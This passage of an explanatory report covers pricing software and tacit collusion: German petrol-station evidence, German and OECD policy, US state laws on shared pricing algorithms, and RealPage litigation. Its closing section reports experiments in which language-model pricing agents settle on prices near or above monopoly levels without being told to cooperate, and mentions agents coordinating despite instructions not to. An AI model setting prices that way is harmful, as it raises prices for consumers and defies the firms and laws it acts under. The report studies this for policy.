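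These results make it harder to test software for collusion. A regulator could copy Calvano and colleagues' experiment by forcing a price cut in a simulated market and checking whether the software punishes it, but the coin-tossing seller would pass. In 2018 the CMA suggested that an authority could check whether a program gives weight to future profits. But Ecer and Ekmekci's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* cites work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which programs that gave weight only to immediate profit still reached high prices, because they learned from correlated data. Calvano and colleagues would not call this collusion, a term they reserve for high prices that depend on reward and punishment.

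### Margins at German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. An inquiry by its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that oil companies could change prices at their stations almost simultaneously by monitoring each other. According to Internationale Kartellkonferenz's *Sector inquiries and remedies*, the government responded in 2013 by setting up a Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Stations report every price change to the unit in real time, which allows drivers to compare prices in an app and pricing software to track every competitor's prices.

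Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they had to infer this from the stations' behaviour. Two of them explain the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

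- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when vendors were starting to promote the software.

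Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, an ambitious manager might buy the software and improve the shop at the same time. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether an individual station would. This works only if the brand's decision affected margins through the software alone. If a brand also changed its general pricing policy when it adopted the software, the result would be distorted.

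They found that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by roughly 15 per cent. There was no such increase at stations with no local competitor. This is the best evidence that the software weakened competition, because a program that only forecast demand better should have raised margins there too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had.

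The margin is a small part of the price of petrol. If a station previously earned 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase in its margin would add 3.2 cents to the price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, gives an increase of 28 per cent for markets with two stations, a figure from a 2020 draft of the study.

Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment for price cuts in the simulations, but it could also be ordinary price matching that a person had written into the software. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody outside the companies could see the programs or knew whether neighbouring stations used the same one.

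### Online shops and airlines

Brown and MacKay collected prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily and two changed them weekly. The retailer with daily changes charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one for the same products. This matches the example, in which the slower shop also charges more, although real retailers differ in many ways besides pricing speed.

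The economist Leon Musolff studied Amazon Marketplace sellers that used automatic repricing programs. Many of the programs undercut competitors step by step, which should have driven prices down to cost. Some avoided this by regularly jumping back to a high price, which led competitors' programs to raise their prices too before the undercutting started again. The programs followed written rules, so a regulator could find the jump in their settings.

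Ecer and Ekmekci also describe a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues, which compared fare changes at airlines that adopted AI pricing with those at other airlines. Adoption was associated with fares 2.5 per cent higher on average and 5.5 per cent higher at the low end. This could reflect weaker competition, or software that better predicted what each passenger would pay. The German study is more convincing because it can compare stations with and without local competitors.

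### Why nobody was punished

Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company. They add that in most countries a firm does not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own initiative, even if prices rise.

The answer might be different if the stations shared a vendor. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competing stations had used it knowing that it pooled their confidential data, their position would have been similar to that of RealPage's landlords. But German stations' prices are public by law, and a program can learn a lot from those alone. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software stations use, which would at least show whether competitors share a supplier.

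The Bundeskartellamt examined the stations' frequent price changes in a wider inquiry that ended with *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025). It found no indications of specific infringements. It was mainly concerned about the wholesale market, where it decided to try a new power.

### Germany's power to act without an infringement

A sector inquiry examines a whole industry instead of a suspected offender. Until 2023, the Bundeskartellamt could not order remedies based on such an inquiry. Section 32f(3) of the German Competition Act now lets it do so if it finds a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition", even if nobody has broken the law. It can require firms to separate parts of their business, change their contracts or give others access to data. This power resembles the CMA's power to investigate markets.

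In March 2026, parliament strengthened the power as part of a package of measures against high fuel prices, which had risen sharply because of the war in Iran. The new version applies to every industry. Rengier and Preetz, lawyers who advised a major oil company on the legislation, compare the two versions in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026).

| | From 2023 | From 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A formal finding first, then a separate decision on remedies | One decision |
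| Firms that may face remedies | Those that contributed significantly to the problem | No explicit limit |
| Ordinary competition law | The authority must first consider it likely to be inadequate | No such condition |

As worded, the new version would let the authority impose remedies on petrol stations whose programs had each learned to match price cuts, without showing which station was to blame. The authority would first have to complete a suitable inquiry and show harm to competition. Rengier and Preetz expect constitutional principles of fault and proportionality to limit what it can order. In *Tightening of § 32 f GWB*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) called it "highly problematic" to give an authority general powers that they think belong to the legislature.

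### The fuel case

The Bundeskartellamt (2025) used the power for the first time in March 2025, in the fuel wholesale sector. Fuel wholesalers rely on two price information services, Argus Media and S&P Global, which publish detailed and current market prices. The authority suspected that this made it easier for wholesalers to collude tacitly, a risk unrelated to self-learning software.

The authority asked the two services for information, including the identities of the traders who report prices to them. The services appealed, and in April 2026 a court in Düsseldorf ruled that they did not have to answer until it had decided their appeals. According to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the court questioned whether the authority could demand information at all in such a case. It thought that the services' sources deserved protection under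 press law, and that the services should not have to remedy a problem in the fuel market because they do not trade in fuel. The court said its view applied to the stricter law as well.

The last of these doubts could matter for pricing software, because a vendor such as a2i Systems does not sell petrol either. The EU's Court of Justice held an outsider liable in *AC-Treuhand*, but only for helping a cartel. If the Düsseldorf court is right, the authority might have to change the behaviour of thousands of stations one by one, even though the simplest remedy would be to change the program.

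The Bundeskartellamt suspended the case and took it to the Federal Court of Justice, according to MLex's *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026). The case was still suspended at the end of July 2026.

### One price increase a day

The fuel package also directly limits what the stations' software can do. Since 1 April 2026, a station may raise its prices only once a day, at noon, though it may cut them at any time. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €100,000.

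The rule could make collusion harder or easier. A program can no longer test a price increase, withdraw it and try again an hour later. A station that matches a competitor's cut also can't raise its price again until the next noon, so punishing the competitor becomes more expensive. But the station that made the cut can't reverse it before then either, which may discourage it from cutting. And every station now knows when its competitors can raise their prices, which makes it easier for them to raise prices together.

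Austria has had a similar rule for 15 years. Rengier and Preetz cite studies from there with conflicting findings of lower prices, higher profit margins for oil companies, and no significant effect on prices.

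## The OECD's assessments from 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, the Competition Committee of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly rich democracies, discussed how governments might respond if software began to collude tacitly. One option was to make firms wait before changing their prices. Germany's rule of one fuel price increase a day, which came nine years later, resembles this option.

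The Committee brings together officials from national competition authorities to compare their experience. It cannot bind governments or decide cases. Before a discussion, OECD staff write a background paper and governments can send submissions. The staff papers do not necessarily reflect members' views, but they are influential. Modrall (2017), in *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, called the papers for the 2017 meeting "the most authoritative discussion" of the subject so far. Authorities in at least ten countries published papers on algorithms and competition between 2019 and 2021, although some would probably have done so without the OECD's work.

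### Could a thousand sellers collude?

Authorities usually worry about tacit collusion only in markets with very few sellers. In the OECD background paper *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső argued that software might make tacit collusion stable "in virtually any market structure" if it let firms see each other's prices and react fast enough.

A simple model shows why. Several firms sell the same product and share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market until they react, and the price war that follows leaves nobody with any profit. With n sellers and a reaction time of k years, collusion holds when

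1/n ≥ 1 − δᵏ.

The left side is a colluding seller's share of the profit. The right side is the fraction of the market's total future profit, valued today, that an undercutter could collect before the others react. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 a year, the limits are as follows.

| Number of sellers | Slowest reaction at which collusion holds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 1 year |
| 100 | 5 weeks |
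| 1,000 | 3.5 days |

In this model, a thousand sellers could sustain collusion if they used programs that checked prices every hour, but not if they were shopkeepers who checked once a week. The model assumes that every seller notices every price cut, and it doesn't explain how a thousand sellers would arrive at the high price or keep newcomers out. Calvano and colleagues later found that their simulated programs colluded less successfully in groups of four than in pairs. Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső acknowledged that in 2017 nobody had evidence of how algorithms affected prices in real markets.

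### A "meeting of algorithms"

Courts often describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds". The OECD's staff asked whether the law should also recognise a meeting of algorithms. If a shop programs its software to copy the market leader's price, and the leader responds by raising its price, the program could count as an offer to collude and the increase as an acceptance. A firm could also make an offer by publishing its pricing program, and competitors would accept by using the program. Or two programs might adjust their prices in response to each other until they settled on the same one, much as negotiators would.

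The staff reached no firm conclusion, and Amazon's Project Nessie shows why the question is difficult. Amazon raised prices where it expected other shops to follow. If copying a price counts as an offer to collude, those shops made one. But they may only have wanted to avoid losing customers, without knowing that Amazon was testing their reactions. Defining agreement to include them would make ordinary price matching risky. A court could exclude them by requiring proof of intent, but that would probably exclude self-learning programs too.

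The staff also discussed who should be liable when a program colludes. The legal scholar Salil Mehra had offered three choices: the program, the people who deploy it, or nobody. The staff rejected the last because it would let firms escape the law by using software. They noted that the law treated programs as tools and held their operators responsible, but expected this to become harder to justify as programs grew more independent. A court might then have to examine the program's instructions, safeguards and what it was rewarded for to decide whether anyone could have anticipated the collusion.

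### The options and their drawbacks

Authorities could act without a new definition of agreement. They could study markets where pricing software was common, and some could then order remedies. They could also review mergers more strictly. If software makes collusion possible among four or five firms, an authority might examine the risk of coordination when a merger reduces five competitors to four, not only when it reduces three to two.

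Audits seemed less promising. Ezrachi and Stucke had pointed out that a program might contain only an instruction to maximise profit, that auditors would struggle to keep up with software that keeps learning, and that it may be hard to stop a program from using public information.

The staff also considered three kinds of regulation:

- **Price caps.** These might give firms an obvious price on which to coordinate, and so raise prices in markets that would otherwise be competitive.
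- **Rules that make collusion unstable.** Governments could encourage secret discounts, or require firms to wait before changing a price. But customers would have less information, and prices would respond more slowly to changes in supply and demand.
- **Rules on algorithm design.** Programs might have to ignore competitors' most recent price changes, or respond only to the average price in the industry.

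In the model above, two firms could collude even if each took a year to react, so a short delay would probably do little to prevent collusion in a market with few sellers.

The staff thought design rules would probably restrict competition least. Suppose five shops charge $100 and one cuts its price to $90. The average falls to $98. A program that matches the average will cut its price by only $2, so the discounter keeps most of its advantage and has more reason to offer the discount. But the rule would be least useful with only two shops, where collusion is easiest, because a program can calculate the other shop's price from the average and its own price.

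### The American submission

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were more sceptical. In a footnote to the US submission to the 2017 meeting, they called scenarios in which AI made decisions that nobody had programmed "too speculative to consider at this time".

The agencies also objected to treating interdependent pricing as illegal. They wrote that American antitrust law protects competition and does not control prices. If several firms unknowingly buy identical pricing software, their prices may align, but the firms have not agreed on anything. The agencies preferred to address this risk by blocking mergers, partly because designing a remedy for firms that merely react to each other is so hard.

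The agencies were much less permissive about firms that knowingly share software. If competitors sign separate contracts to use an algorithm, with a common understanding that the others will use it too, that understanding can help prove an illegal agreement. The agencies did not say that the algorithm also had to use confidential data. The Justice Department later used similar reasoning when it claimed that landlords agreed to align their rents through RealPage.

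The footnote soon looked mistaken, because within three years Calvano and colleagues had published simulations in which programs learned to collude without instructions. The concern about remedies, which Breyer shared, has proved better founded.

### More evidence, but few cases

The Committee returned to the subject in June 2023. Capobianco and his colleague Daniel Westrik could now draw on the simulations and an early version of the German petrol study. In the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), they still called the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms disputed and knew of no case of tacit collusion by such software. Surveys suggested that a substantial minority of firms tracked competitors' prices automatically, but few of those let software change their own prices without human approval.

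Capobianco and Westrik now thought the biggest threat came from competitors using the same vendor, and advised authorities to look for markets where shared vendors were common. A shared vendor does not always mean collusion. A 2018 French complaint alleged that pricing software had helped car makers coordinate spare-part prices, but the case ended in 2022 without a finding of wrongdoing.

They also collected newer proposals, including two from the legal scholar Michal Gal. One was to pay a seller to run a "disruptive" algorithm that would keep its prices low. The other was to freeze the lowest price in the market for a time. If the cheapest shop had to stay at $18, a competitor charging $20 could drop to $17.99 and win that shop's customers before it could respond. But a shop that expected this might avoid being the cheapest.

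Gal had also asked whether practices that make collusion easier, such as competitors telling each other which data their algorithms use or how they make decisions, should be illegal in themselves. If they were, an authority could act against such an exchange without proving that it had led to an agreement.

The OECD had become more optimistic about audits. According to its *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023), an authority can begin with a company's internal documents, then test how the program responds to different inputs, and ask for the code only if necessary. More authorities also had the staff to do this. Of the 32 surveyed in 2022, 19 had a data unit, compared with 11 of 35 at the end of 2019. Collusion remains harder to audit than the conduct of a single firm, because it also depends on competitors' programs.

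### Seven countries compared

In October 2025, the OECD reported in a note for the G7 competition summit in Canada that the countries' competition authorities had similar concerns about algorithmic pricing and had responded mostly with studies and guidance. The few cases involved traditional price-fixing, exchanges of information or hub-and-spoke arrangements. In one, Britain's energy regulator found in 2019 that two suppliers had agreed not to target each other's customers and had used software to block attempts to do so.

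The countries differed more over who might be liable. In a joint study in 2019, the French and German authorities distinguished two ways a vendor can align its clients' decisions. It can give them the same or similar code, or pool their data. The authorities considered the clients' awareness of this important in deciding whether they had broken the law. Japan's authority has suggested that a vendor that supplies most of the pricing software in a market could itself be guilty of "private monopolisation" if it coordinates its clients' prices without their knowledge. The authority would then not have to prove what each client knew. This approach would not help if competitors' programs came from different vendors and had learned to collude by themselves.

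In 2024 Italy's competition authority reported that airlines flying to Sicily and Sardinia did not yet use AI widely to set fares and relied mainly on fixed rules and human control. Investigators can examine such rules more easily than a self-learning system, so authorities may still be able to explain many high prices without interpreting an opaque model.

### Who is liable for an AI agent?

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (November 2025) concerns industries that use AI rather than those that build it. Much of it is about the benefits of AI. If AI lets a small team do work that once required a large skilled workforce, new firms can enter more easily, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

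The OECD defined agentic AI as several AI agents that work together and divide up tasks. It called the technology "still nascent" and left its effects on competition and liability for its conduct to future research. It also discussed ways to keep firms accountable, such as making systems easier to audit and having people oversee them.

The G7 note mentions two possible standards for liability. One depends on whether the firm took reasonable care and could have foreseen the collusion, and the other on how far the firm had authorised what the program did. They could lead to opposite results. If a retailer tells its AI agent not to coordinate with competitors but the agent does so anyway, the retailer might escape liability under the second standard because it did not authorise the coordination. Under the first, it might be liable if published experiments had already shown that such instructions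 often fail. The risk of such liability would give firms a reason to test their agents before using them.

### What countries have adopted

By December 2026, governments had tried several of the options from 2017, though often for only one industry or company.

| Option from 2017 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market studies | Most G7 countries |
| Remedies without an infringement | Britain, Iceland and Mexico had this power by 2017; Germany added it in 2023 |
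| Closer review of mergers | The US merger guidelines of 2023 recognise that pricing algorithms can make markets more transparent |
| Audits | RealPage's settlement allows a monitor to inspect its code |
| Limits on price changes | Petrol stations in Austria and, since April 2026, Germany |
| Rules on algorithm design | RealPage's settlement; some American laws on shared pricing software |
| Price caps to prevent algorithmic collusion | None in the OECD's papers |
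| A definition of agreement that covers purely tacit collusion | None in the OECD's papers |

Most of these measures would not cover the programs that most worried the OECD's staff in 2017, those that learn to collude without a common vendor. The power to order remedies without an infringement could cover them, but the OECD's papers give no example of an authority using it in this way.

### Is existing law enough?

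According to the G7 note, competition authorities have indicated that traditional enforcement may be enough. The French and German authorities concluded in 2019 that EU law allowed them to address the concerns they had identified at the time. The law covers agreements whatever technology the firms use, and the cases so far have fallen within it. A broader ban could also punish firms for adapting independently to their competitors, which EU law expressly allows.

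Some doubt that the remaining risk is serious. Businesses and others who commented to Japan's authority called parallel conduct by pricing algorithms "somewhat unrealistic" because each company has its own data and way of working. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that software will collude, but companies that use pricing software have an interest in avoiding new rules.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that existing law is enough, because if tacit collusion is lawful, authorities can't prosecute it, however common it is. When the CMA consulted on its 2021 paper, respondents generally thought that existing law covered most harms from algorithms, but some made an exception for tacit collusion by self-learning software. The 2023 background paper described this as a potential "enforcement gap" and mentioned a proposal to close it by no longer defining agreements and concerted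 practices through communication between firms. Courts would then need another way to distinguish collusion from ordinary price matching. Germany avoided this problem by expanding its competition authority's powers instead.

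## Laws aimed at shared pricing software

Some American states and cities now regulate pricing software directly, so that a plaintiff has less to prove about what the software's users agreed to. One reason was the slow pace of litigation. The City of Berkeley (2025) said in its findings on rent-setting software that it was acting "instead of waiting for court processes which may take years to resolve".

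California's law covers every industry but requires a conspiracy or coercion. Under New York's law, which covers only rental housing, a landlord's reliance on a certain kind of program can by itself count as an unlawful agreement.

### California's AB 325

AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, California's counterpart to the Sherman Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 6 October 2025, along with a companion law that raised the Act's penalties, and AB 325 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

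The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology", that at least two persons use and that draws on competitors' data. The algorithm must use this data to recommend or set a price or a commercial term such as output, or to influence it in another way, for example by keeping it stable or in line with others. Prices include wages under the law, so it also covers employers who use a common program to set pay.

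The definition does not distinguish between public and confidential data. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, explains that even public data can enable collusion when competitors process it in similar ways. A firm that develops and uses its own pricing tool is unaffected.

It is still legal to use or sell a common pricing algorithm. A vendor or user breaks the law only in one of two situations:

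- It uses or distributes the algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy that illegally restrains trade.
- It uses or distributes the algorithm and coerces someone else into adopting a price or term that the algorithm recommends.

Neither ban mentions knowledge or recklessness, though it would be hard to conspire with or coerce somebody by accident.

The conspiracy ban adds little, because conspiring to fix prices was already illegal whatever tools the conspirators used. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith describe the prohibited conduct as unchanged. The coercion ban could cover more conduct because it does not require an agreement, but the statute does not define coercion. A vendor is probably coercing its clients if it cancels the contract of any client that rejects its prices. It is less clear whether a vendor coerces clients by scoring them on how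 often they override its recommendations, as Cendyn allegedly did with hotels.

Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher on vendors. The April 2025 version would have banned distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more persons, intending them to use it to set or recommend prices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 325* (2025). Legislators also dropped a ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) interprets this as a sign that legislators were wary of discouraging innovation.

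The change to the pleading standard may matter more than either ban. It applies to every complaint under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve software. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Federal courts also ask whether a conspiracy is plausible, but California's legislators thought those courts had dismissed too many algorithm cases by demanding more than plausibility.

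Suppose five petrol stations adopt the same pricing program and their margins rise. A federal judge might dismiss a complaint by drivers because each station had its own good reason to buy the program. A Californian judge could not dismiss it merely because the drivers hadn't ruled out that explanation. The drivers would still need to allege some facts that pointed to an agreement, and to prove the agreement at trial, but they would have a better chance of seeing the program's code and the stations' emails before then.

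### New York's ban on rent recommendations

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 16 October 2025, and it took effect that December. It was the first state ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, software performs a "coordinating function" if it does all of the following:

1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two owners or managers who are not under common ownership or management.
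2. It analyses this information by computation, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to an owner or manager.

A landlord who knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents "based on recommendations" from such software has made an unlawful agreement. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* points out that the landlord may not even have to charge the recommended rent, since using it as a basis for the decision may be enough. A vendor is also liable if it knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement not to compete, for example by licensing software that performs a coordinating function.

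New York's law has no exception for public data, so it is much stricter than RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, which lets the company use competitors' advertised rents when it prices a flat and train its models on some old confidential data. As worded, the law's definition does not require two landlords to use the same program. A single landlord who wrote a program to read other landlords' advertisements and suggest a rent would seem to meet all three parts of the definition.

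### City ordinances

The original text of Berkeley's ordinance, quoted in JD Supra's *RealPage Opens New Front in Algorithmic Pricing Challenges*, made it illegal to "sell, license, or otherwise provide" a coordinated pricing algorithm for setting rents or occupancy in the city, and barred landlords from using one. The term covered any computation that used data to recommend or predict prices "in direct or indirect coordination with one or more competitors". This wording did not distinguish public from confidential data or mention knowledge or recklessness, so the ordinance's scope depended heavily on what counted as indirect coordination.

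Philadelphia's ordinance has a narrower rule on data. It bans software that helps landlords coordinate by collecting nonpublic data on prices, supply and occupancy and recommending rents, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses or $2,000 per violation. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists such a lawsuit in a Philadelphia court against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords that the Justice Department had also sued. Ordinances in Minneapolis and Santa Ana, California, took effect in March and April 2026.

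### Are rent recommendations protected speech?

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025, arguing that the ordinance violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A federal judge declined to block the ordinance at a hearing that month. The judge said the First Amendment would not protect the software if landlords used it to fix prices (Miller, 2025, *RealPage fails to convince US judge*). The city had meanwhile agreed not to enforce the ordinance for the time being, so RealPage did not need an emergency order (Mealey's, *Stay Of AI Rent Pricing Rule Eliminates Need For Restraining Order*).

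Berkeley considered amendments to its ordinance in July 2025, and the ordinance took effect in January 2026. RealPage dropped its case on 14 January and cannot bring the same claims again, so no court made a final ruling in the case on whether a city may ban such software. Megha Nagaram of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argued in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* that the lawsuit appeared to discourage other governments from passing similar laws. If so, the effect did not last, since New York acted within months.

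RealPage made a fuller argument against New York's ban in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). It argued that the Supreme Court has held that creating and passing on information is speech, and that giving expert advice can be too. In the company's view, a rent recommendation is both, even if software produces it, and New York restricts this speech because of its content, since the ban applies only to advice about rents and lease terms. RealPage also argued that the ban favours one viewpoint, because software may still calculate rents under the state's rent stabilisation and affordable housing programmes, and that it favours certain speakers and listeners, because a tenant may use a chatbot to negotiate the rent while the landlord may not use the same chatbot to set it.

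If a court accepts this, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that the ban serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. RealPage argued that New York could enforce its existing antitrust law instead. The company also said its software priced only about 2 per cent of the state's rental units and no more than 21 per cent in any area, too few to support a conspiracy.

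According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), New York answered that it was regulating anticompetitive conduct, and that landlords who use the recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement. This is a strong answer where there is a conspiracy. Cartels make their agreements through speech, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protected the emails between Trod and GB eye. But New York's law does not require the state to prove that landlords had an understanding with each other, so the difficult question is whether a legislature can turn advice into unlawful conduct by declaring that anyone who follows it has made an agreement.

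In April 2026 RealPage told the court that a new Supreme Court ruling against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy clarified which test applied (Dixon, 2026, *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge*). The judge later granted a preliminary injunction, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on free speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). That wording suggests a close case. The order covers only part of the law, which the attorney general cannot enforce while the case continues. New York asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

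A disclosure rule may be easier to defend than a ban. Another New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It survived a free-speech challenge from a retailers' association, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. But such a notice would do little about collusion, because tenants would still have to pay the rent even if they knew software had set it.

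### The landlord with a chatbot

Critics usually say that these laws catch harmless tools. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that AB 325 would take businesses back to "pre-technological times". It pointed out that retailers use pricing algorithms to offer competitive prices, estate agents to value homes, and airlines to respond to demand. Part of its criticism concerned the use of nonpublic data, but legislators had already removed the ban on that. The final law addresses most of the rest, because an airline can keep using a shared program as long as it does not conspire or coerce anyone.

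New York's law is more open to this criticism. RealPage quotes one of the law's sponsors, who conceded in the Assembly that small landlords who use ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet "may fit the profile of price fixing". RealPage adds that a landlord could break the law by averaging a few advertised rents in Excel.

The requirement of knowledge or recklessness does not solve this problem, because a landlord who tells a chatbot to look up the neighbours' rents does so knowingly. Prosecutors would probably leave small landlords alone, but RealPage replies that a right to free speech should not depend on prosecutors' restraint. RealPage says an individual who breaks the law faces up to four years in prison.

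Whether the tool is harmless depends on how many landlords use it. One landlord who asks a chatbot for advice has no effect on the market. If most landlords in a town use the same chatbot and all get advice not to undercut their neighbours, tenants could pay more even though nobody intended it. A legislature could therefore limit its ban to programs that price a substantial share of a local market. RealPage's 2 per cent figure would then help the company under the law as well as in arguing against it. But a landlord has no way of knowing how many others use the same chatbot, so such a rule would work better against vendors than against users.

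### Congress and the states

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in January 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would ban companies nationwide from using competitors' nonpublic data to run or train a pricing algorithm. It would also presume an agreement when direct competitors share sensitive information through an algorithm to raise prices, and let antitrust authorities audit the software.

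Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides it. AB 325 would be an odd target, since the department has argued that competitors can break the law by jointly using a pricing algorithm.

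If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect on state pricing laws would depend largely on how it defined the laws being overridden. AB 325's pleading rule would probably survive because it covers every conspiracy under the Cartwright Act. New York's ban would be more vulnerable because it applies specifically to software.

### Two shops and one language model

Suppose two rival shops sell the same headphones. Each uses an AI agent to set its prices, and both agents run on the same general-purpose language model. The shops share no data and have never discussed prices, but each agent reads the other shop's public price every hour. Competition would bring the price down to $100, yet both agents settle on $110. The table shows how the laws would apply and what would change if the businesses were landlords.

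| Law | Two shops | Two landlords |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Not without a conspiracy or coercion | Not without a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's law | No, it covers only rental housing | Probably, if the injunction does not prevent it |
| Berkeley's original ordinance | No, it covered only rental housing | Only if using the same model is "indirect coordination" |
| Philadelphia's ordinance | No, it covers only rental housing | No, the agents use only public data |
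| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | Probably not, without nonpublic competitor data | Probably not, without nonpublic competitor data |

In California, the model might well count as a common pricing algorithm, because both shops use it and it takes a competitor's price into account. The shops could reply that the relevant methodology is the whole agent, including each shop's own instructions. But they would not need to win this argument, since neither has conspired with or coerced the other. A customer might claim that an agent coerces its rival by answering every discount with a deeper one. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, because firms also compete by cutting prices.

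The result would change if the owners had chosen the same model because each expected it to keep the other's prices high, and had told each other so. That would be evidence of a conspiracy, even though the agents used only public prices.

Two landlords in New York would face greater legal risk. Each landlord's agent would combine that landlord's records with the other's advertised rents, analyse them and recommend a rent. Even an agent that never looked anything up might be covered, because the definition includes training, and a general-purpose model has probably been trained on web pages that list many owners' rents. The model's developer would be harder to pursue, because the state would have to show that the developer knowingly or recklessly facilitated an agreement, and the developer may not know that any landlord uses its product to set rents.

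The businesses could also share data without either of them noticing. If the developer trained its next model on its customers' conversations, one business's confidential plans could influence the advice the other received. The federal bill's ban on training with nonpublic competitor data could then apply, but AB 325 would still require a conspiracy or coercion.

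## Pricing experiments with language-model agents

Since late 2023, researchers have run simulated markets in which language-model agents set prices for competing sellers. In most of these experiments, the agents set prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate with each other. Results differ on how well these high prices hold up when there are more sellers, when the sellers use different models, or when someone tells the agents not to collude.

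### One market and two prompts

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) set the pattern for most later work. It put a language model in charge of each of the two firms in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used to test Q-learning programs. As before, a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93.

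In each period, an agent receives its goal, its unit cost, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, and its own past sales and profits. It also receives the notes it wrote in the previous period, because a language model otherwise retains nothing between calls. It then outputs an explanation of its reasoning, updated notes and a price. It receives no information about how demand works or whether its competitor is a computer program.

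Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, both of which told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The profit prompt added that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The sales prompt instead reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each version ran 21 times for 300 periods with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The sales prompt led to an average price of $1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. The agents had not learned anything new from the sales prompt, since agents with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

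When each firm used a different prompt, the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm might therefore be tempted to undercut its competitor by rewording its agent's prompt.

The main finding from the GPT-4 experiments has held up on newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was $1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used the more recent GPT-6-Luna in five markets. In three of them, both firms' prices settled within 23 periods into a range from halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to 20 per cent above the monopoly price. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price.

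### Why the agents avoided price cuts

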